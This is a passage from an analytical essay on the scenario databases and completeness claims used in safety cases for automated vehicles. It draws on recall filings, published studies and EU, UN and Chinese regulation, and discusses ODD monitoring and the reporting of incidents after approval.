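In Europe, the emphasis is on combining databases. An EU funding call on CORDIS, *Generation of scenarios for development, training, virtual testing and validation*, asks for quality assurance throughout the processing chain and for reliable merging of scenarios from different sources. SYNERGIES plans to attach quality metrics to each selected set of scenarios, covering the completeness of the data and the coverage of the ODD. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* states that test results have value as evidence in a safety case only if the developer also documents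 the validation of the methods and tools, including the scenario database and the software that selects scenarios from it. A developer who uses another organisation's database therefore can't rely on its reputation. If there is no documentation of the validation, somebody has to carry it out.

### What each check protects

The table matches the checks to the premises of the argument from the database to the road.

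| Check | Premise it supports | Error if the developer skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of positions and speeds | The tests stand for the whole catalogue | The tests use the wrong gaps and speeds, and near-accidents are false or missing |
| Field of view and occlusion | The database represents the ODD | Time when nobody could see counts as time when nothing happened |
| Label audit | The catalogue is complete for the database | The analyst rejects a real hazard or accepts a false explanation |
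| Precision of detection | The catalogue is complete for the database | False scenarios raise the coverage score |
| Recall of detection, by type of scenario | The database represents the ODD | The estimated exposure is too low, possibly most of all for dangerous scenarios |
| Place, season, driver and recording vehicle | The database represents the ODD | The frequencies are right only for the recorded roads and drivers |
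| Reporting of minor crashes | The database represents the ODD | Hazards that human drivers usually survive unhurt are missing |
| Time, position and weather of each recording | The vehicle stays inside the ODD | The developer can't estimate how often conditions leave the ODD |
| Plausibility and replay | The system passes its tests | The vehicle passes or fails a test that could not happen on a road |
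| Traceability and versions | The catalogue is complete for the database | Nobody can repeat the search, and a software update looks like a change in traffic |
| Duplicates | The database represents the ODD | The limit on the unseen mass is too low |
| Separate check data | The database represents the ODD | The catalogue fits because its builders had already seen the data |

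## Cases in which the distinction breaks down

The quality checks depend on knowing what the database is, what the road is, and which of the two a given factor belongs to. Any of these can be unclear. This occasionally makes the claim about the database worthless, but more often the developer only has to word one of the two claims more carefully.

### Factors without a label

An analyst discovers that the catalogue lacks a hazard by coming across the hazard in the data, which requires a label or a measurement that shows it. Spilled diesel had neither. Even when a label exists, it depends on where somebody drew the line. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, point out that an American definition of heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm an hour and the German weather service's at 10 mm. (Tjark Koopmann, of the German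 Aerospace Center, is not the Philip Koopman of the heavy-tail argument.)

Suppose a database holds three accidents of one type, in rain of 8, 12 and 15 mm an hour. Heavy rain is DB-necessary under the American definition, because all three accidents happened in it. The German definition does not count the rain in the first accident as heavy, so the analyst has to look for another hazard. Because the same recordings can lead to different results, anyone claiming completeness has to specify the definitions used as well as the database.

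A closed list of categories is a more serious problem. Hauer and colleagues note that the six manually defined types in their recorded city data prevent the discovery of new ones. If a developer then uses the same six types as the catalogue, the catalogue is complete for the database by construction. The completeness claim is true but uninformative, because nothing in the data could have contradicted it.

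Keeping recordings that show more than their labels do makes it possible to look for missing labels. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, a study of triggering conditions, the ISO 21448 term for conditions that set off a system's weaknesses. The weakness they studied was that a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, sometimes fails to detect an object.

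Experts first drew a diagram of the conditions they suspected of causing missed objects, including occlusion, reflections and weather. The researchers used 80% of their data, most of it from European highways, to estimate how strongly each condition affected the others and the rate of missed objects. They then searched the remaining 20% for scenes that contained more improbable observations than the diagram allowed for. On average, fewer than 4% of these scenes qualified, few enough for the experts to examine one by one.

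In the run that the experts examined, the test for missed objects flagged 62 scenes, and the experts suggested a new triggering condition for 33 of them. These included dense traffic, the dimensions of a vehicle, construction work and cars loaded on a trailer. The database had no labels for the last two, so no query would have found them, but a person could see them in the scene. Eight of the scenes pointed to errors in the labels. The experts found no new condition in 29 scenes, but Adee and colleagues stress that this does not prove there was none.

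The distinction still holds here if "the database" means the raw recordings, labels and definitions together. An unlabelled trailer that is visible in the recordings is a gap between the catalogue and the data, which an analyst can close. Diesel on the road that no sensor could detect is a gap between the data and the real world, even if it was present at every crash in the database.

### Correlates and causes

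Adee and colleagues added traffic density to their diagram and repeated the search. The number of improbable scenes fell by about 25% for missed objects and about 50% for occlusion, and the experts accepted traffic density as a triggering condition. (They could not decide whether city driving was another, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads.) But Adee and colleagues concede that a third, missing variable may explain the apparent effect of traffic density on missed objects.

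Suppose most of the dense traffic in the recordings was on one motorway with noise barriers, and reflections from the barriers make the lidar miss cars. Traffic density then predicts the failures in the database very well. On a busy road without barriers, it predicts failures that do not happen. The more dangerous error is on a quiet road with barriers, where the developer expects no failures but the lidar misses a car.

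*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) shows how a correlation can lead to a harmful design. In its example, a camera misses fewer objects when the light on them is bright, but only because the weather affects both the light and the camera. The following invented numbers show the same effect.

| Weather | Light on the object | Objects | Missed | Miss rate |
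| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Bright | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |
| Clear | Dim | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Fog | Bright | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Fog | Dim | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |

In both clear weather and fog, the camera misses a larger share of bright objects than of dim ones. Overall, however, it misses 3.7% of bright objects and 10.5% of dim ones, so brightness seems to help. This happens only because nearly all the bright objects appear in clear weather, when the camera misses a smaller share of objects.

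To find the effect of making everything bright, the analyst has to keep the weather as it was:

P(miss if all objects are bright) = Σ P(miss | bright, weather) · P(weather) = 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 7.4%.

The camera currently misses 6.3%, so brightening every image because of the correlation would raise the miss rate, assuming that brightening an image has the same effect as brighter light. In the example by Gansch and colleagues, which also uses made-up probabilities, this mistake raises the miss rate slightly, from 5.5% to 5.66%. Choosing medium brightness instead, based on the causal analysis, lowers it slightly, to 5.39%.

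The calculation requires weather data. Without it, the analyst sees only 3.7% and 10.5%, and recording ten times as much of the same data would only make these misleading figures more precise.

The same problem affects hazard catalogues. In the eight invented drives, a catalogue that listed "a gap of more than 60 m" instead of aquaplaning would pass the test of DB-necessity, but a developer who tested the vehicle's response to long gaps would learn nothing about how it responds to aquaplaning.

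Some methods also build in the assumption that the analyst has listed every cause. A fault tree traces a failure back to combinations of basic events. Gansch and colleagues drew one for an invented two-sensor perception system, and in the tree, the system never misses an object if traffic is never dense. They also modelled the system as a causal network, which allows for dependencies between the conditions and for some failures that none of the listed conditions explains. In the network, avoiding dense traffic reduces failures by a factor of only about 3.6.

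The two completeness claims remain distinct, but the wording needs to change. An analyst who has checked only associations can say that the catalogue is complete for "predicting" the accidents in the database, but should not use Damm and Galbas's word, "explaining". The difference matters when the vehicle drives somewhere else, because a correlation is more likely than a causal relationship to disappear on new roads.

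Causal knowledge can narrow the gap between the database and the real world. According to Koopmann and colleagues, the data for a causal estimate need not match real frequencies exactly, as long as they come from the right context and include enough examples of each relevant variable. In the camera example, the analyst can replace the weather frequencies with those of another city. If only 5% of objects there appear in fog, making everything bright would give a miss rate of 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 4.1%.

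However, somebody has to record every variable in the calculation. Koopmann and colleagues list nine for the effect of reduced friction, including tyre temperature, wheel slip and planned steering. A drone above the road can measure hardly any of these. Planned steering comes from an automated vehicle's planning software, so recordings of human drivers cannot contain it.

Experiments could replace some of this recording. If a researcher assigns a condition at random, other factors cannot systematically distort the comparison. But nobody may put black ice on a public road for an experiment, and Koopmann and colleagues consider it almost impossible to obtain informed consent from everyone in the surrounding traffic. They consider an experiment ethical only if it is expected to reduce the danger or leave it unchanged. Results from a test track or a simulator carry over to the road only if the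 same causes operate in both settings, and the developer needs evidence for that too.

### The vehicle as part of the traffic

Most recordings show human drivers among other human drivers. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer following distance may encounter more cut-ins than those drivers did, and its driving style can also change other aspects of the traffic around it.

Hauer and colleagues give an example in which a software update changes what a recording can be used to test. The recording contains a gap between two cars in the next lane, and the developer wants to test whether the vehicle keeps a safe distance while changing lanes. With one version of the software, the vehicle moves into the gap and comes too close to another car, so the test finds a fault. The next version requires more distance, so the vehicle stays in its own lane. The recording can then no longer be used to test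 lane changes, although neither the database nor the road has changed.

The difference in frequency can also be large. Suppose human drivers stop in a motorway lane for no visible reason once in a million kilometres, and an automated vehicle does so once in 50,000 because its perception of the road ahead is uncertain. The situation "standing in a live lane with traffic approaching from behind" is then 20 times as frequent for the vehicle as in the data. In the earlier bound on the risk, k would be at least 20, even if the recordings came from the right roads in the right weather.

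The frequency θ of each situation in the risk formula therefore depends on the vehicle as well as the road. A software update that halves the frequency of unexplained stops also halves the frequency of the situations that follow from them. The developer can thus make a dangerous situation rarer by changing the software, which is not possible with fog. An update can also suddenly create a mismatch with the database.

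Real-world completeness has to refer to a particular vehicle and fleet size, for instance "complete for software version 12 in a fleet of 500 cars". The fleet size matters because other people adapt to vehicles they meet every day, and because vehicles with the same software may make the same mistake at the same place. More recordings of human traffic cannot show these effects. Simulated road users can react to the new vehicle, but if engineers have fitted them to existing recordings, they react to it as people react to human drivers. Direct evidence is available only once the vehicle is on the road.

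### Scenarios that nobody recorded

Damm and Galbas define DB as a collection of recordings from test vehicles, test-field infrastructure and accident investigations, which excludes generated scenarios. But their argument that machine learning can find the structure of traffic also relies on exposing the algorithms to billions of virtual situations, so the boundary between recorded and generated data was already somewhat unclear in 2018.

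Generative world models blur the distinction further. They learn from recordings how traffic scenes develop and can then produce continuations that never happened. *CounterScene* (2026) uses such a model to turn recordings of safe scenes into crashes. In one recorded scene, a car merging from a side road yields and leaves the ego vehicle enough room to pass. The method identifies the yielding car as the reason there was no collision, removes its safety margin and generates a collision. In another scene, it makes the car behind accelerate into the ego vehicle while leaving the surrounding traffic largely unchanged.

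It is hard to say whether this collision is "in the database". The road, the cars and their starting positions come from a recording, but the crash does not. If the developer stores it alongside the recordings, several of the earlier measures lose their meaning:

- **Coverage.** In the highD example with two rare categories, generating 328 scenarios for the sparse combinations would raise the tag-based coverage from 45% to 100% without a single new recording.
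- **Unseen mass.** One generated variant of every recorded scenario reduces the Good–Turing estimate to zero, just as duplicates do.
- **DB-necessity.** One generated tree crash on a dry road is enough to make aquaplaning unnecessary for tree crashes, whether or not such a crash has ever happened.

The distinction fails when the database includes generated scenarios, because the database then consists of whatever the generator can produce, and the generator can produce more at any time. The developer can restore the distinction by marking each scenario as recorded, altered or fully generated, and using only the recorded ones for counts and completeness claims.

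Generated scenarios remain useful as tests. The merging driver who fails to yield is surely a real danger, and a developer can add such a driver to the catalogue, as an expert might. This may bring the catalogue closer to real-world completeness. But the generated crash comes without frequency data, so the developer cannot tell from it how often merging drivers fail to yield or how much else the catalogue is missing.

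A generator can also leave out a hazard without anyone noticing. Koopmann and colleagues mention simulators that do not represent black ice, or that ignore it when calculating tyre grip. As a partial check, they suggest calculating the same causal effect from different sets of variables, which is often possible. If the results differ, the simulation is probably invalid. A simulator that consistently leaves out black ice might still pass.

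### Traffic that has changed since the recording

A fixed version of a database doesn't change when traffic does, so a catalogue that is complete for that version remains complete. However, the assumption that the database represents the road no longer holds. Koopmann and colleagues cite personal mobility devices, such as electric scooters, whose arrival required changes to existing causal models. A developer with recordings from before the scooters arrived could have correctly claimed completeness for the road at the time, but the same claim would be false today.

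The safety case with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Situations within the ODD that the database does not represent contributed 10⁻⁷ to its total of 5 × 10⁻⁷ serious failures per hour, and the limit was 10⁻⁶. Suppose the time spent in such situations doubles every year because a new kind of vehicle is spreading. After t years the total is

4 × 10⁻⁷ + 2ᵗ × 10⁻⁷,

which reaches the limit when 2ᵗ = 6, or after about two years and seven months. The vehicle, the tests and the database are the same as on the day of approval.

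The distinction works well in this case, and this case is arguably the best reason for having it. It needs restating only for databases that keep growing. If a completeness claim refers to "our database" without specifying a version, each new recording can make it false. A database that spans many years also mixes old traffic with new. Suppose a company has recorded the same number of hours in each of ten years, and scooters appeared only in the last two, at ten encounters per 1,000 hours. The average over the whole database is two per 1,000 hours, a fifth of the current rate.

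### Three recalls

Outsiders find it hard to tell these cases apart in real incidents. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Three recent recalls by Waymo concern situations that most drivers would recognise. Nobody outside Waymo can say whether a situation was missing from its scenario database without knowing what the database contained, but the filings give some evidence of whether the vehicles recognised what was in front of them.

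The simplest of the three cases concerns school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* states that Waymo's vehicles could drive past a stopped school bus, although no collisions resulted and the sensors for detecting people continued to work. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to but not including the 5 November 2025 release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, the buses, the road and any database could have been the same before and after the update. Even if the database had been complete in both senses, the vehicles would still have become less safe, because test results from one version of the software did not hold for the next.

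The second recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove on. The system therefore had a category for the situation but responded to it wrongly.

The defect description covers only faster roads, which may mean that the vehicles responded correctly on slower ones. If so, a developer who tested "flooded road" only at low speeds would have had the right category but the wrong range of speeds. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD to exclude more of the weather and places in which a vehicle might encounter a flooded, faster road. Vehicles would then encounter fewer floods, but their ability to handle them did not improve.

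Motorway construction zones are the hardest to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April 2026, in which vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into the construction area.

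For the second group, Waymo said the vehicles had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the motorway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If they did not recognise the zone, their perception failed in a known kind of situation. If they recognised it and drove in to avoid something else, the problem was the combination of two familiar elements. A catalogue with separate categories for construction zones and hazards in the lane would include both elements but no test of how the vehicle chooses between them.

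Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more appropriate priority and slow down when the vehicle may be in one. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update. On 5 November, three vehicles entered another active construction closure, on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

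Construction zones were thus a known hazard by November at the latest, in Area 2 of ISO 21448. Adding the category to a catalogue would have achieved nothing, since Waymo had already recalled its vehicles over it. But some concrete scenarios within the category were still unknown, namely the layouts of cones, signs and traffic that the update did not cover. Whether construction zones were "in the data" therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the data.

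The reports describe 16 entries into construction zones, but on only four dates. Unlike a group of human drivers, vehicles running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. Counting the entries as 16 independent failures therefore overstates the evidence about how often the software goes wrong, although each vehicle that enters a zone still adds to the risk to road workers.

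Later in November, Waymo issued two further recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed motorway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hand signals raise the problem of vocabulary again. A database may contain many recordings of police officers in the road, but if they are labelled only as "pedestrian", an analyst cannot count how many were telling traffic to wait.

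A recall notice has to describe the situation it concerns, so even a situation that nobody had thought of would look familiar by the time the public read about it. These recalls therefore don't show that unknown situations hardly matter.

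## Updating the database and the claim after vehicles are approved

Suppose a driverless car drives over a fire hose lying across a street, and version 7 of the database contains no hoses. The catalogue is still complete for version 7, but after enough such events the developer can no longer assume in the safety case that version 7 represents the road. They can add the new recordings and establish the claim again for version 8, narrow the ODD, or withdraw the safety case and take the vehicles off the road.

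### From an incident to an update

Somebody first has to notice the event. Collisions and emergency braking are easy to find in a vehicle's logs, but a car that doesn't recognise a fire hose may drive over it without braking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, lists 17 kinds of occurrence that the vehicle must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to a remote operator. The list does not include driving over a hose without braking. Manufacturers must also collect data from other sources, and the best source in this case would be the fire brigade.

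An analyst then compares the event with the catalogue. The result determines what the developer has to repair.

| Finding | What was wrong | What the developer has to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings in the database show hoses, but the catalogue has no such category | The claim about the database | The catalogue, and the search that missed the hoses |
| Neither the database nor the catalogue contains hoses | The assumption that the database represents the road | The database and the catalogue |
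| The catalogue has hoses, but only at lower speeds | The range of values tested | The logical scenario |
| The vehicle passed a test with the same values | The simulation, or a later software update | The test, or the rules for retesting |

Damm and Galbas want software to make this comparison. With a catalogue written in ordinary words, two analysts may disagree about whether "obstacle in the lane" includes a flat hose. Damm and Galbas propose Traffic Sequence Charts, a visual language in which each scenario is a precise condition that a recorded stretch of traffic either satisfies or does not. They consider OpenSCENARIO inadequate for this because it can express examples of desired behaviour but not conditions that all behaviour must satisfy.

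The comparison also requires a record of what the vehicle perceived and how it planned its path. If the vehicle did not perceive the hose, its record will satisfy the chart for an empty road, so the analyst also needs the original video. The EU's list of data for each occurrence covers the reason, date, time, position and software version, but not the surrounding traffic, so a developer who stores only these data cannot make the comparison.

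The recording provides only one concrete scenario, so engineers adding the hose to the catalogue have to supply other hoses, angles and speeds themselves. They also know very little about how often vehicles encounter hoses. If the fleet has met one hose in 10 million km, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one in 400 million km to one in 1.8 million km.

Retesting has to include the old scenarios, because a change that makes the vehicle stop for hoses may also make it stop for strips of tar. Passing the new hose tests is weak evidence about the next unfamiliar object, since the engineers designed the change around hoses. Finally, the developer updates the fleet. Until every vehicle has the update, the developer can narrow the ODD, as Waymo did after the flooded road. For hoses, this could mean keeping vehicles away from streets where the fire brigade is at work.

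### A rule for reopening the claim

A developer who repairs each gap separately may not notice that gaps are becoming more common. Setting a numerical limit in advance can reveal this. The following rule illustrates such a limit with invented numbers and is not a legal requirement.

The example safety case includes the assumption that at most one hour of driving in 100,000 contains a situation within the ODD that the database does not represent. At an average of 50 km/h, this limit is one such situation per 5 million km. At exactly that rate, a fleet that drives 10 million km a month would meet two a month on average. The monthly number varies by chance, so the developer reopens the claim only if the fleet meets six or more in a month.

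| True rate per million km | Average number per month | Chance of six or more in a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (the limit) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 93% |

If the rate doubles, the rule takes nearly five months on average to respond. A lower threshold would shorten this delay but cause more false alarms. Even with a threshold of six, a fleet exactly at the limit has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

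The analyst has to compare each event with the version of the catalogue in the safety case. If the developer extends the catalogue after every event and counts only events that are new to the latest version, a hundred encounters with hoses count as one. But several vehicles that run into the same hose on the same evening should count as one event. The threshold also has to allow for events that nobody notices. If the developer finds out about only half of all events, the average number of known events at the limit is one a month instead of two, and the threshold should be four.

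This rule covers how often unrepresented situations occur but not how dangerous they are. The safety case also depends on the assumption that the vehicle fails in such situations at most once per 100 hours. If this holds and each situation lasts at most an hour, the chance of a serious failure in the first five is below 5%. A serious failure among those five should therefore reopen the claim immediately, even if the monthly numbers are low.

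Some changes should lead to the claim being re-examined before anything goes wrong. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) discusses what to re-examine when an approved vehicle starts work on a particular route. For intersections, for example, it lists differences in their number, in speeds and in the kinds of road user, as well as new obstructions to the view. Less of the work needs repeating if the approval assumed unusually difficult conditions, but the people responsible for the route can check this only if the manufacturer discloses which conditions it assumed.

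### Detecting an exit from the ODD

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD description. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle must recognise rain and snow, time of day, light conditions, fog, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. It must anticipate leaving the ODD where it can. At the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest possible place, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s².

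Time and position are easy to check with a clock, a satellite receiver and a map. Weather is harder because it can change suddenly. If a car travelling at 100 km/h enters dense fog and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about seven seconds and 96 m to stop. It is outside its ODD for at least that long, even if its monitor reacts instantly, and it may then be stopped in a lane where other drivers can't see it.

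The monitor cannot detect changes in conditions that the ODD description omits, such as diesel on the road. It can also measure a listed condition wrongly, for instance by classifying black ice as a wet surface. It does not react to unfamiliar situations inside the ODD either, such as a fire hose on the road on a dry afternoon in a mapped district, because they pass every check on the EU's list.

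The vehicle needs a separate detector for unfamiliar objects and behaviour, in line with Koopman's advice to detect surprises. If a situation missing from the database occurs once every 100,000 hours and the detector gives a false alarm every 100 hours, there are 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Stopping at every alarm would create more danger than it prevents, so perhaps the vehicle can only slow down and save the recording for an analyst.

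A faulty ODD monitor also distorts the statistics. Manufacturers must report operation outside the ODD to the EU authorities, but if the monitor misses an exit, the vehicle's log shows normal driving, so a manufacturer with a worse monitor could report fewer exits. A developer can check for missed exits by comparing the positions and times in the logs with weather records. If the records show heavy snow on 40 trips and the monitor reported it on only 30 of them, it missed a quarter. Developers can't check for spilled diesel this way because there are no comparable records of it.

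### Sharing incidents between manufacturers

In 2018, Damm and Galbas proposed "community learning", in which vehicles learn from each other's mistakes as well as their own. Each vehicle would send data on risky situations, including near misses, to a database maintained by an independent public body. Analysts would study the data from all manufacturers and distribute what they learned to every vehicle that can receive updates. This requires a permanent observation system in each vehicle. It also requires replacing one-off approval with a permanent safety procedure, so that every safety-relevant change goes through a proven process. Damm and Galbas also argue that community learning is in the manufacturers' interest, because a company that works alone bears the whole liability for every update.

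Suppose a hazard occurs once in 50 million km and five manufacturers each drive 10 million km a month. Each manufacturer would take five months on average to encounter the hazard itself. If they share their data, the first encounter comes after one month on average, and the other four can then prepare for the hazard without having had an incident.

Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle. Damm and Galbas point out that a vehicle's ability to perceive, predict and control a situation depends on its makers' intellectual property, and that a shared description has to be precise enough for approval without revealing that property. The public body could publish the scene (the hose, the street and the light) and keep the reason for the failure confidential, because other manufacturers need only the scene to test their own vehicles.

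Parts of this system exist. Manufacturers with an EU approval report to the authority that granted it, which passes the reports to the other authorities and the Commission. The periodic reports are meant to contain aggregated figures per hour or kilometre, but authorities can request the data behind them. The reporting rules don't require anyone to pass a new scenario to other manufacturers. In the United States, NHTSA collects incident reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 it applied to renew the requirement for three years, with a lighter reporting burden and a sharper focus on safety-critical information. Organisations exchange scenarios through Safety Pool, but in return for credits rather than in response to incidents.

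### What regulators require

The EU regulation sets a minimum list of scenarios, which apply where relevant to the ODD. The manufacturer must generate others to cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. The approval authority then chooses test cases that give "sufficient" coverage, but the regulation does not quantify "sufficient". The manufacturer also submits a "safety concept" with a hazard analysis, acceptance criteria and validation results, which amount to a safety case. The authority examines this concept through spot checks and tests.

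After approval, the manufacturer must report critical occurrences without delay. It has a month to report other problems that it needs to remedy. Its yearly report must show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval. The manufacturer must also include new safety-relevant scenarios in the yearly report, or in a one-month report if it has changed the vehicle because of an unreasonable risk. It must have processes for dealing with safety gaps found after registration. If an authority discovers major breaches that the manufacturer does not address immediately, the authority withdraws the certificate for the manufacturer's safety management, and the vehicle may lose its approval as a result.

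None of this requires completeness. The closest provision is the one on reasonably foreseeable situations, which the French Ministry of Ecology lists under "completeness of risk analysis". The EU regulation does address claims limited to a database, by recommending that the parameters of critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". A manufacturer who tests only recorded gaps would not be following this recommendation.

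The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. The rules have two matching texts because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle from one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the text under a 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition.

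The UN rules rely mainly on the safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show, without fixed test procedures, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative said at a session in March that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that validation must combine virtual, track and real-world testing. Its summary of the requirements does not include a complete set of scenarios.

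In August 2026, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The article doesn't mention a safety case or in-service reporting. But China's representative at the UN said in January that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft UN text, with more detailed provisions, so it probably includes both.

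| Rules | Scenario coverage | Safety case | In-service reporting | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required, without a numerical threshold | Required, as a "safety concept" | Required | Not required, only "reasonably foreseeable" situations |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Virtual, track and road tests, without fixed procedures | Required | Required | Not among the main requirements |
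| China's standard of 2026 | Simulation, field and road tests | Probably required | Probably required | Not among the reported requirements |

### Public roads as a laboratory

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (November 2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University argues that approval under the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles behave. Regulators have instead limited where the vehicles may drive, tested the behaviour of the whole system rather than the workings of its components, and moved part of the testing to public roads and the period after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a laboratory that keeps expanding.

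This is largely right as a description. The European regulation leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, even after an authority has accepted the remaining risk. In *MEP Question* (2026), published by the European Driving Schools Association (EFA), the Commission described plans for cross-border testbeds to make it easier to try out highly automated vehicles on open roads before full deployment. Experts cited by China Daily call China's first step into conditional automation a controlled experiment for collecting real-world data.

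Regulators argue that some questions can only be answered on the road, and that they keep the risk small in the meantime. UN News (2026) presents continuous monitoring as the way to assess real-world performance after deployment. The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under the scheme for such vehicles. The Commission lifted this limit first for automated valet parking, where vehicles move very slowly, and added safety requirements and validation through selected scenarios.

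A rough calculation shows how the limit reduces the number of deaths that occur before a problem is discovered. The 2022 regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indicative criterion. Suppose a new type is ten times worse than this and each vehicle drives 3,000 hours a year. In the first year, 1,500 vehicles would drive 4.5 million hours and cause four or five deaths on average, while 100,000 vehicles would cause 300. The deaths would reveal the problem in either case.

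The limit also delays proof that a safe vehicle meets the criterion. By the failure-free formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. If the manufacturer adds 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year, the fleet will take a little over three years to drive that long. A fleet with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would cause three deaths on average in that time.

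More testing before approval would not have provided certainty, so Eriksson's criticism does not show that regulators should have waited for it. But the criticism does make good monitoring much more important, because pedestrians cannot opt out of the experiment. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, warns that Europe's monitoring has not kept pace with vehicle software. The warning is about systems that assist a human driver, but driverless vehicles depend on monitoring even more. Regulators could answer part of Eriksson's criticism by requiring each manufacturer to state before approval, as in the illustrative rule, how many unfamiliar situations would reopen its claim. The EU regulation requires acceptance criteria for the remaining risk but sets no such number.
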